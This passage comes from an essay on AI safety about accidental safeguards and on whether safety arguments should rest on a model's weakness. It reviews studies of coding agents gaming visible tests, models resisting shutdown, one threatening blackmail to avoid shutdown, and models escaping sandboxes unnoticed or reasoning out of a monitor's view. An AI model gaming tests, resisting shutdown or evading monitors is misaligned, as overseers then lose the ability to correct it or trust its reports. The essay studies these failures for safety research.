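Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how search affects reward hacking in coding agents. They gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a simple file reader to an operating system kernel, with visible tests of each feature. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together as the specification required. The gap between the visible and hidden test scores measured reward hacking. Nearly all agents passed almost all visible tests. Claude Code's gap was about 43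 to 48 percentage points under all three search strategies tested.

More search steps did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and the worst cases often became more extreme. The effect of the search strategy depended on the agent. A method that explores several branches gave Codex its best hidden-test score but OpenCode its largest gap. Some programs were clearly exploits, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But a buggy program written in good faith can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, so the gap overstates deliberate gaming.

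### Where harder search helps

In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests. Nearly every model did well on the visible tests, and stronger models did no better there, but they passed more of the hidden ones. A developer who kept a weaker model for safety would have got programs less faithful to the specification. Larger agents also earned more true reward in Pan and colleagues' Riverraid experiment, and true reward did not fall for four of the nine proxies Pan and colleagues tested.

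More optimisation is useful when the score is accurate. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model learned to explain which features had determined a decision, and the researchers could compute exactly how good each explanation was. Over 150 training steps on this exact score, the model's average on new cases rose from 0.731 to 0.871. With a less accurate score, the model learned to list eight features when only three mattered. Such a list is bound to include those three, so it can pass a verifier that checks only for them without being a good explanation.

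The score used to train a model doesn't have to be perfect. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), researchers trained a model on programming problems using another language model as the judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked early and then declined while the judge's score kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score reached 0.869, close to the 0.884 that the model achieved when the researchers ran its code against real tests. They tried each judge only once. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a stronger verifier reduced exploitation in medicine and science questions but did not eliminate it. The stronger verifier agreed with a panel of reference models 92 percent of the time, compared with 76 to 82 percent for the weaker one.

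The benefit also depends on the problem. In the evolutionary search study, after researchers removed the exploits and accounted for computing use, evolution beat independent sampling by 5 percent or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. It won by 23 to 28 percent in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem of arranging points so that the smallest triangle between them is as large as possible. Small edits to a good program kept improving the result there, so a weak search would have missed those gains.

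Larger reasoning budgets also have mixed effects. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), a model solved 11 of 15 hard coding tasks in a single attempt, 13 with more reasoning, and 14 when a reviewer checked its work. The reviewed version used fewer tokens than the one with more reasoning. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that longer reasoning lowered accuracy on tasks built to expose this problem, but not on standard arithmetic tests. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) cites a public leaderboard of AI agents where higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most runs. These declines need not involve reward hacking, since a model that reasons for longer can also abandon a correct answer or follow an irrelevant detail. A cap on reasoning may therefore improve results even if it doesn't prevent any exploitation of a faulty score.

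## Observations of current systems as their limits loosen

Most AI agents in use in 2026 are language models that work through a task by writing text, running programs and reading the results. Many of their limits are unintended. The models make mistakes that add up over a long task, can process only a limited amount of text at once, may not remember earlier sessions, and solve hard problems better when they write out their reasoning. Each of these limits could be an accidental safeguard, and all of them are loosening as developers build more capable systems.

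### How long a task a model can finish

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed measuring a model's ability by its 50 percent time horizon. This is the time humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. If a model succeeds at half of the software tasks that take a skilled engineer four hours, its time horizon is four hours, however quickly the model works. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities models need for AI research were still growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

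This kind of time horizon measures what a model can finish, whereas a planning horizon determines how far ahead rewards matter to an agent. A short time horizon can still prevent some of the failures that a short planning horizon prevents, because a model that aims at a distant result has to complete the steps towards it. Suppose a model is equally likely to fail during each hour of human work. With a time horizon of one hour, it completes a harmful plan that would take a person ten hours about once in 1,000 attempts. With a time horizon of 12 hours, it succeeds about 56 percent of the time. The example shows how quickly the protection provided by a model's incompetence can disappear, although real failures are less evenly spread and a harmful plan may need skills that software tasks do not test.

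The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. According to Cotra, time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. The model released two and a half months before Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about five hours. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long humans take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

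Multiplying a task's length by a given factor also does not always raise its difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) analyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in how hard they are for AI. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI system than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones. If a harmful plan falls in the range where difficulty hardly changes, a small improvement could bring it within reach.

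Models appear to handle much shorter tasks in everyday work than benchmark results suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For the same models, at a success rate of 80 percent, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Models may therefore become able to carry out plans whose steps they can check as they go, such as breaking into a computer, well before plans that depend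 on reading a messy situation correctly.

### Context, memory and learning after release

A model's context length is how many tokens (words or parts of words) it can take into account at once. OpenAI's GPT-3 could handle about 2,000 in 2020. akimakimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, lists 256,000 for xAI's Grok 4.2, released as a public test version in February 2026, and some other models accept a million. An agent with a short context cannot act on a pattern that stretches further back than it can read, and MC-AIXI's prediction trees restrict it in much the same way.

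A model without memory between sessions cannot resume an earlier plan unless something in its surroundings reminds it. Many products now save notes or past conversations and show them to the model later, because users dislike repeating themselves. Forgetting offers weaker protection than BoMAI's design. BoMAI remembers earlier episodes but gains nothing by planning beyond the current one, whereas a forgetful model may favour a long plan and fail to continue it only because it forgets, an obstacle that saved notes would remove.

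Most developers also stop training a model before they release it, so people use the same version that was tested. xAI, however, advertised weekly improvement cycles for Grok 4.2 instead of retraining that takes months. With weekly updates, the results of a safety test that takes longer than a week apply to a version users no longer have. Frequent updates could also lengthen the model's effective horizon. If a company chose each week's version by how many users had stayed, the selection would act as an outer loop like the one that led Krueger and colleagues' short-sighted agents to act for later reward.

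### Reasoning that people can read

The best-documented accidental safeguard in current systems is the need to reason in writing. A language model can perform only a limited number of sequential operations per token, so it has to write down intermediate results to solve a problem that needs more. For example, if a problem takes 300 steps, each of which depends on the one before, and the model can perform 50 steps per token, it has to write down at least five intermediate results before it can answer.

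Developers encouraged models to write out such steps, known as a chain of thought, because this improved the answers. It also let people, and other AI models acting as monitors, read part of how a model reached a decision. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this offers a rare chance to notice an intention to misbehave. They added that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour, as all known oversight methods do. They also said that the opportunity may be fragile, so they asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

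In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence that this safeguard is weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are declining, some faster than AISI expected. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any steps. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while no earlier model had solved problems that take them more than about six.

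*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) links this ability to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure progress at this stage by perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing, and that some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link and cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times for each token. In the example above, six loops would let the model take all 300 steps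 without writing anything down.

An engineer can preserve a short planning horizon by leaving one number unchanged. A model's need for written reasoning is harder to preserve, because better pretraining weakens it while improving almost everything else the model does.

A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write, so these tests do not measure how much of its reasoning people can read. Wang and colleagues call their measures imperfect proxies for that reason. But models may also be writing down less of their reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers believed Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 statement and later co-wrote the study by Wang and colleagues. The company therefore knew about the safeguard before it weakened,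 but this was not enough to keep it intact.

Written reasoning is also less informative if a model can choose what to show. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little such control in tests, and called this reassuring for safety. By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, although they still struggled to sustain this over tens of thousands of words. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. AISI tested models only under explicit instructions and has no figures on how often they omit content in ordinary use.

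If people can no longer rely on the reasoning, they have to judge a model by its actions. AISI tested this by telling models to escape simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. A newer model that AISI did not identify did so in 32 percent.

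These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64 percent of all Mythos 5.2 runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it got out unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs there. AISI also used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so the figures indicate what the model can do more than what it would do for a customer. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

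Developers might be able to replace the accidental safeguard with a deliberate one. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information,

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid C)$$

where $C$ is the chain of thought, $Y$ is the output, $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output before reading the chain of thought, and $H(Y\mid C)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, and its reasoning always reveals which, the mutual information is one bit. If the reasoning leaves the odds unchanged, it is zero.

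Bakker, Anwar and their co-workers tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable through earlier training, and monitoring improved in all three. In models without that damage, the method also made unsafe answers easier to predict. Like Meister and colleagues' penalty for uneven translations, it directly targets a property that used to result from a limitation. It does not guarantee everything a monitor needs, since reasoning can show what a model is about to do but not why.

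### Shutdown tests on thirteen models

If models were safe because they were weak, the most capable ones should misbehave most. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* examines an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) that seems to support this. The researchers asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of math problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, they sent the model a message saying that the next use of the command would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

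To carry on, a model had to notice that it could prevent the shutdown and then work out how. A weaker model might have failed at either step, in which case its weak search was an accidental safeguard. Or it might have been more willing to stop. Both explanations predict the same result, so we can't tell from the comparison which is right.

When the researchers added a request to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Explaining that the request applied even if it interrupted the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67 percent, and saying that the request took priority over every other instruction lowered it to 2 percent. All three models were evidently able to resist, but they responded very differently to the same request, so ability alone does not explain their behavior.

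Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025) went further and told three leading models that they could shut themselves down by running the command again. Resistance disappeared completely, even when the models were told that they would be wiped out and replaced by a more capable system. A model trying to survive would have had more reason to resist after hearing this, so the original behaviour looks more like confusion about which of two instructions mattered more.

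Thorstad also advises caution because the models in Schlatter and colleagues' experiment could not cause serious harm by continuing, they faced only one task, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4. Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations. In another experiment, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The shutdown theorems describe agents with stable preferences, but these models' answers may depend on the wording of a prompt, so neither experiment tests the theorems.

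### Why comparing models does not isolate a shortcut

More capable models do not always behave worse. In Zhao and colleagues' coding tests, stronger models wrote programs more faithful to the specification, and in the shutdown experiment GPT-5 never resisted once the researchers asked it to comply. But this good behaviour may partly be due to the test itself. 凤凰网 reports that AISI found models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

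Even a real improvement from one model to the next would not show that relaxing a shortcut is harmless, because developers often change the network's size, training data, reinforcement learning, instructions and safeguards all at once. Suppose a new model has a longer memory, which raises its cheating rate by 10 percentage points, and better training, which lowers the rate by 15. Someone comparing the two models would see cheating fall by 5 points and might conclude that the longer memory is safe. But giving the same memory to a model without the better training would raise cheating by 10 points.

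The same difficulty affects the comparison between o3 and the weaker models in the shutdown experiment, and the one between Mythos 5.2 and its predecessors in the sandboxes. Rajamanoharan and Nanda avoided it by changing only the instructions given to the same models, which isolates the effect of the instructions but does not test memory or search. Researchers could test memory by running one model on the same tasks with and without its notes. The ability to reason without writing is harder to isolate. Researchers can forbid a model to write and see how much it can still do, but they cannot restore only its earlier need to write, because the training that removed this need also changed the rest of the model.

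## Whether an alignment argument should rely on a shortcut

A shortcut may reliably keep an agent from doing harm and still be a poor basis for arguing that the agent is safe. Researchers disagree about how much such an argument can depend on an agent's weakness, partly because they mean different things by "safe".

### The Omni Test and robustness to scaling up

*Omnipotence test for AI safety* (Yudkowsky, 2016) proposed a check called the Omni Test. An AI fails if it would cause a catastrophe after suddenly gaining knowledge of every fact and the power to bring about any outcome it chose. Its designers should treat this as a bug, even if they never expect it to have such powers. The AI can pass by noticing that something strange has happened and suspending itself, so it doesn't have to use unlimited power well.

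Yudkowsky compares the bug to a flaw in a rocket's software. Suppose NASA found that an alignment of four planets would crash the code and make the engines explode. Its engineers would fix the code even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years, because a failure in one odd case shows that the program handles some more general case wrongly. Likewise, guesses about what an advanced agent cannot work out or do should not be "load-bearing premises" of its safety.

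The three-step agent from the off-switch example fails this test. At the start of the fifth step, it counts the rewards for steps five, six and seven. If it could bring about any outcome, it would keep the power on and collect three units instead of one. Even without that ability, it would disable the switch if its designers left it within reach through the fifth step. Disabling it then would earn nothing at that step and one unit at each of the next two, while working until the power goes off would earn only one unit. The agent's horizon is the same in both cases. The short horizon protected the switch only because the agent could not reach it after the second step.

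Yudkowsky also considers it a bug if an AI searches for a way to do harm or to get around a security measure, even if its designers are sure the search will find nothing. By this standard, weak search is a worse safeguard than a short horizon, because an agent with weak search would carry out a harmful plan if it found one, while an agent with a short horizon may consider the plan and reject it because it gains nothing within that horizon.

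The alternative is to replace the guess with a check. For example, a pause button protects people only if the AI never gains abilities faster than its programmers can react. Yudkowsky would have the AI pause itself whenever it detects a new ability that nobody has approved.

Garrabrant (2018), in *Robustness to Scale*, states a similar requirement in terms of gradual improvement. A proposal is robust to scaling up if it does not depend on the AI being too weak to cause trouble. One way to check is to ask what would happen if the AI maximised whatever it is optimising. For example, designers might restrict an AI so that its best way of reaching a goal also produces a side effect they want, but a stronger version might find a way around the restrictions. Garrabrant expected stronger versions to arrive, perhaps quickly, because AI was still near the start of its growth. Time horizons on software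 tasks have since grown rapidly, which supports that expectation.

### Reasons to allow some reliance

Paul Christiano objected to part of the Omni Test in the discussion under a web copy of Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*. He considered a system with many parts, or a world with many AIs, in which one becomes omniscient and the rest do not. He thought safety in that case would be nice to have but was a lot to ask, and he did not expect huge gaps in ability to open up unnoticed. He added that designers might be able to say fairly precisely how large a gap is safe. Yudkowsky replied that the system should detect such a gap and then limit the stronger part or suspend itself.

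In the off-switch example, designers can meet Christiano's condition exactly. An agent that plans four steps ahead leaves the switch alone. With five steps, disabling it and leaving it are worth the same at the second step, and with six the agent disables it. Designers who can set the horizon therefore know how much further the agent could plan before it would disable the switch. They know far less about a language model. METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was so uncertain that nobody could rule out frequent success at a harmful plan that takes a person 20 hours. Christiano's objection is a reasonable defence of limits that designers can measure, but they can't measure most of the weaknesses of language models.

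Garrabrant also concedes that robustness to scale is very hard to achieve, so people may have to use systems that lack it and take care not to push them too far. They should at least realise that their system lacks it. People who rely on an accidental safeguard usually don't realise this, because nobody has identified the safeguard.

The Omni Test itself allows designers to use an AI's limitations as a backup. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI designed not to want unapproved contact with the outside world. Its designers might still put the hardware in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case the design fails. They should first assume that all such backups will fail and make the AI harmless without them, then assume that the harmless design has failed and add the backups.

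A shortcut can be one of these fallbacks, but its value depends on what else could fail at the same time. Suppose an AI's design has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, and a shortcut would fail to contain an unsafe AI 10 percent of the time. If the two failures are independent, the overall risk is 1 percent. But suppose the design is most likely to fail in a more capable version, and the computing power that makes that version more capable also relaxes the shortcut. The risk could then be close to 10 percent, the same as without the shortcut.

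### Inability arguments

In safety cases, developers already present a system's weakness as evidence that it is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) illustrates the main types of safety argument with a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant. In a control argument, it is safe because he is in jail, and in a trustworthiness argument, it is safe because he doesn't steal.

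To make an inability argument, testers list ways the AI could cause a catastrophe. They then design harmless proxy tasks that the AI could do if it could carry out those plans. The developers train the AI on human demonstrations of the tasks and show that it still fails. They must also show that it will keep failing throughout the period of use, even as it learns. It has to fail by a wide margin, because better tools or prompts could make it more capable after the test.

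Clymer and colleagues think this can be strong evidence. For example, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they consider the argument weak for more capable systems, because an AI that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities.

An inability argument has to hold even if someone removes every restriction and publishes the model, so many shortcuts cannot support one. Anyone with the three-step agent's code could change the three to a ten. A language model's failure at long tasks is better evidence if it persists after serious attempts to train the model to succeed.

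*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability and later ones mostly would not. A worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) shows this change in progress. One part of the case is that a misaligned AI could cause unacceptable harm by scheming only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had a basic awareness of its situation, so lacking either would be enough to rule out such harm. The paper also notes the possible objection that an AI without this awareness could still cause harm, and predicts that future versions of the case will leave out the inability argument.

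### What short-sighted systems could do

A temporary safeguard may be worth relying on if people make good use of the time it gives them. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that much of the work needed to make advanced AI safe doesn't require an AI with long-term goals. A short-sighted system could write research papers under supervision, run brief experiments, look for bugs in code and test security measures. Humans could consider the long-term consequences themselves.

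Such a system might help with a long-term goal that its users could not reach alone. In Carlsmith's example, someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year and asks an AI what to do next. The AI cares only about the reward it gets for each suggestion. If the user can recognise good suggestions but not come up with them, the AI's best strategy is to make good ones. MONA relies on much the same idea when an overseer approves each step. If the AI can fool the user, Carlsmith expects it to offer plans that look good but don't work, which is less dangerous than plans for taking control.

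Carlsmith lists several reasons to remain pessimistic. The most important tasks may be too hard for humans to check, and developers may not know how to give an AI only short-term goals. Other people could easily turn a powerful short-sighted system into a far-sighted one, or get better results by training a far-sighted one from the start.

Developers also want their systems to care about the future in some ways. If a user asks for help building a bomb, the model should refuse even if the bomb will not go off for ten years. A system that ignored everything after the conversation would not count the explosion as a reason to refuse, so its developers would have to reward refusal within the conversation.

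### Whether trained systems approach the ideal

The case against relying on shortcuts is strongest if AI systems come to resemble ideal agents as they improve. If they don't, the ideal agent's failures may never occur, in which case a shortcut that blocks them is unnecessary.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, defend the study of ideal models without assuming that engineers will build anything like them. They compare it to calculating what physical law implied for spaceflight before anyone had launched a spacecraft. AIXI is uncomputable, so they rely on versions that need only finite computation. These models can reveal hazards worth investigating, such as an agent that depends on humans for its rewards and therefore tries to replace them with a more reliable mechanism. The same research also shows how much the ideal depends on its assumptions. If the environment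 can alter an agent's memory, a very simple agent that acts at random can sometimes outperform the most intelligent deterministic one.

*Unbounded analysis*, an article on reasoning about agents with unlimited computing power, suggests that stronger agents may sometimes move closer to the ideal. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how to play perfect chess by searching every possible game. Early chess programs had odd habits that came from their particular algorithms, whereas modern ones seem to just play good moves. But every chess program has the same precisely specified goal, to win under fixed rules. Training may leave a language model with goals that nobody specified, so greater skill would not necessarily bring it closer to maximising its reward.

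Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a system trained by reinforcement learning probably would not seize control of its reward. Suppose a human presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn what the button does, but it will have no habit of acting to get the button pressed. It may avoid pressing the button itself, because that would train it to care less about rubbish. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but does not expect real systems trained by reinforcement learning to become like AIXI as they improve.

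Turner's argument doesn't apply to every method. Value iteration, which controlled the Camera Dropbox agent, carries a large reward back to every state from which the agent can reach it, however far away. That agent therefore pursued its reward exactly as an ideal agent with the same horizon would. A neural network that learns from its own attempts may never try the action that leads to the largest reward. (*When is reward ever the optimization target* records a disagreement on this point: the writer Gwern holds that many reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward.)

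Language models exploit their tests, but in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* Turner says this is different from trying to change the reward signal. A model that writes the expected answers into its code has found an unintended way to complete the task. When Anthropic ran an experiment that tried to lead a model gradually towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. However, Turner has become less confident on one point, because language models have already read about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen an existing tendency to think about them.

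Turner's distinction affects which shortcuts are useful. If trained systems do not aim to control their reward signal, keeping them from learning how it works prevents little. Weak search could still prevent them from finding unintended solutions, which is the failure researchers have actually observed.

Wyeth (2026), in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, replies that AI systems are about to become more like AIXI. Companies want models that work for weeks and keep learning. Such a model would receive rewards many times during a task, and after training on a great variety of tasks, it might pursue reward in new situations too. Wyeth considers the possibility that the model is instead pursuing a goal that coincides with reward only until something changes, such as the year, but asks why a new date would disrupt the model's aims and not its abilities.

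This comparison between aims and abilities is open to doubt. A model with a false belief about the world will tend to fail at what it attempts, which gives it a reason to correct the belief, but a model whose aim has changed may pursue the new aim just as successfully. Wyeth also accepts that results about AIXI will hold for real systems only in the limit, if at all, and so looks for safety measures that would still work if real systems resembled AIXI only roughly.

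### Whether agents outgrow their limits

More generally, capable systems might lose their irrational features by themselves. Krueger (2019), in *Let's talk about convergent rationality*, calls this view the convergent rationality thesis. For example, a program that learns to sort pictures into categories could reach perfect accuracy by changing its test so that every picture belonged to the same category. In Krueger's experience, ordinary learning programs do not do this even when they have the chance. According to the thesis, they would start to if they became capable enough and training pushed them hard enough.

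Krueger suspects that the thesis is wrong, because designers can choose to make an agent short-sighted or give it a flawed model of the world. An agent might improve its reasoning in some ways without crossing certain limits. But it may also get around a limit that no one has relaxed. OpenAI trained simulated robots whose control programs had no memory. Its researchers believed that the robots sometimes stored information in the position of their arms, which a test of the program alone would have missed.

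Agents that build other agents might remove some limits and keep others. One commenter on Krueger's post imagines an otherwise rational agent that is certain 51 is prime. It would not build this certainty into a successor, because it would expect any intelligent agent to work out that 51 is prime. The successor would then discover that 51 is 3 × 17. Another commenter considers an agent that always cares only about the next hour. It might build a successor that would always care only about the first hour after it was created. Krueger replies that an agent that optimises only its current decision would have no reason to build a successor.

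Experiments with language models give mixed evidence. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that larger models behave more like expected-utility maximisers when they choose between hypothetical outcomes. If an ideal agent values one outcome at 10 and another at 0, it values an even chance of each at 5. The larger the model, the closer its values for such gambles were to what this rule requires.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) looks at mistakes instead of preferences. It divides a model's error into bias, a tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance, a tendency to make different ones:

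$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

An agent that steadily pursues the wrong goal makes errors that are mostly bias. In a synthetic environment, variance made up most of the error as models became larger. The paper compares failures that come mostly from variance to industrial accidents.

The two results are compatible, because a model can have consistent preferences and still act on them erratically. If large models fail mostly through inconsistency, a shorter planning horizon may do little good, since no distant goal is causing the failures. Random errors can also cause harm that an ideal agent would not.

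People who want to rely on a shortcut need some evidence, though not proof, that AI systems will never approach the ideal. A commenter on Krueger's post argues that even a 1 percent chance of convergence should affect how developers plan, and that a strategy that assumes it won't happen needs strong arguments. Krueger responds that researchers should try to reduce the overall risk as fast as possible, which can mean improving methods that nobody fully trusts. Both positions are reasonable, because a safeguard can be worth having even if it is too uncertain to justify a more dangerous system.

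### Three claims about safety

People who say that an AI is safe may mean that this system is safe now, in one setting and for a limited period. They may mean that its successors will be safe when its shortcuts are relaxed. Or they may mean that its design is safe, so that an agent with the same goals and the same way of choosing actions would do no harm however capable it became.

| Case | This system now | Its successors | The design |
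|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, with a three-step plan | Safe while the switch is out of reach after step two | Unsafe with plans of six steps or more | Unsafe, because staying on earns more reward |
| Mugging, with 10,000 rollouts and a one-in-a-million threat | Refuses to pay 99 percent of the time | With a million rollouts, pays 63 percent of the time if the threat is vast | Unsafe if the agent's utility has no upper limit |
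| Camera, with a ten-step horizon | Safe while the hack takes more than ten steps | Unsafe once the horizon is long enough for the hack | Unsafe, because the reward pays for a second box |

All three agents might pass a safety test today despite having an unsafe design. The claim that they are safe now also holds only under certain conditions. In the camera case, the hack takes 15 steps. If someone moved the boxes so that it took only ten, the agent would count a reward of 1.90 for blocking the camera and 0.94 for behaving as intended, so it would block the camera even with the same horizon.

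The risk also depends on how long the agent is used. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a safety case might have to show that the probability of a catastrophe during the period of use is below 0.1 percent. If one of a million possible actions is disastrous, the agent that picks the best of 100 random actions has a one in 10,000 chance of disaster each time, so it would reach that threshold after about ten decisions.

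*Context disaster*, an article on AI systems that behave well only while they are weak, includes a version of the mugging case. During development, the AI considers mostly ordinary explanations of the world and makes sensible decisions. A more intelligent version with the same goals and the same way of weighing evidence also considers vast and improbable universes, and tiny chances of enormous effects begin to dominate its choices.

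Tests of the weaker version give limited evidence about the stronger one. The article compares this to sampling one barrel to learn about another, which works only if the barrels are alike in the relevant way. An AI that knows what its testers hope to see is even harder to judge. Yudkowsky, quoted in the article, imagines worrying that a business partner is a con man who will steal ten billion dollars on Wednesday. Asking the partner for five-dollar bills on Tuesday would not help, because an honest partner and a con man would both hand them over. The three-step agent cannot deceive its testers in this way, so an ordinary test of it is more informative.

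A design that is safe in its ideal form can be unsafe when approximated. Garrabrant describes an AI that predicts what humans would approve of and acts only on those predictions. With perfect predictions, it would do nothing that the predicted humans would reject. A weaker version makes mistakes. If it bases some predictions on others, those mistakes can multiply until it seems to pursue a random goal, so better predictions would make it safer.

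The Omni Test evaluates a design, while an inability argument covers a particular system during a particular period, so both can be right about the same agent. They conflict only when someone argues that a successor or a design is safe because the present system lacks some ability, or treats a flaw in the ideal agent as proof that a weak system is dangerous today.

### Making an accidental safeguard a designed limit

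Suppose the developers of the camera agent discover that its ten-step horizon keeps it from blocking the camera. They keep the horizon for that reason and record the decision. The agent behaves exactly as before, so it is as safe now as it was, but the developers have better grounds for claiming that it is safe.

The developers can now also make a control argument. In the diamond analogy, this relies on keeping the robber in jail rather than on the robber being an infant. The argument can remain valid as the AI becomes more capable, but only if the developers protect the model from theft and show that neither the AI nor its users can evade the restriction. They can also choose the horizon with safety in mind. Any horizon from 6 to 14 steps works in this example, so they might choose 8 to leave more room for error.

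The claim about successors changes most, because lengthening the horizon now requires someone to decide that the risk is acceptable. But the pressure to lengthen it is as strong as before, since a longer horizon still raises the measured reward.

Recording the limit doesn't improve the design, because the agent is still rewarded for a second box. To change that, developers have to alter what the agent aims at or how it chooses. They could correct the reward, or use a rule like a quantilizer's, which limits how much more likely a rare action can become even when the agent has more computing power. Wyeth suggests making the agent short-sighted by training it only on short-term feedback, and making it cautious about unfamiliar situations. Any of these changes would create a new design, which developers would have to assess again.

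A designed limit can also fail because the agent removes it, which usually doesn't happen with an accidental one. *Context disaster* describes an AI with a block of code that detects dangerous thoughts, suspends the AI and lets its programmers edit its goals. The code works throughout development, but a more advanced version of the AI realises that the code can only make its current goals harder to achieve, and deletes it. A short horizon might avoid this problem if the agent places no value on any reward it could gain by removing the limit. For this to work, the horizon must be part of what the agent values. If the agent values distant rewards but doesn't search far enough ahead to find them, it will have a reason to extend its search as soon as it understands that the limit makes it miss them.

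## How to find and keep the shortcuts that safety depends on

Developers can turn an accidental safeguard into a designed limit only if they know the safeguard exists. Engineers in other fields have lost safeguards that nobody had recorded, and in two well-documented accidents it is fairly clear what kind of record would have warned them.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and some died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) found that its manufacturer, AECL, had reused software from earlier machines. One of these, the Therac-20, had hardware that monitored the beam independently of the computer. AECL chose not to duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

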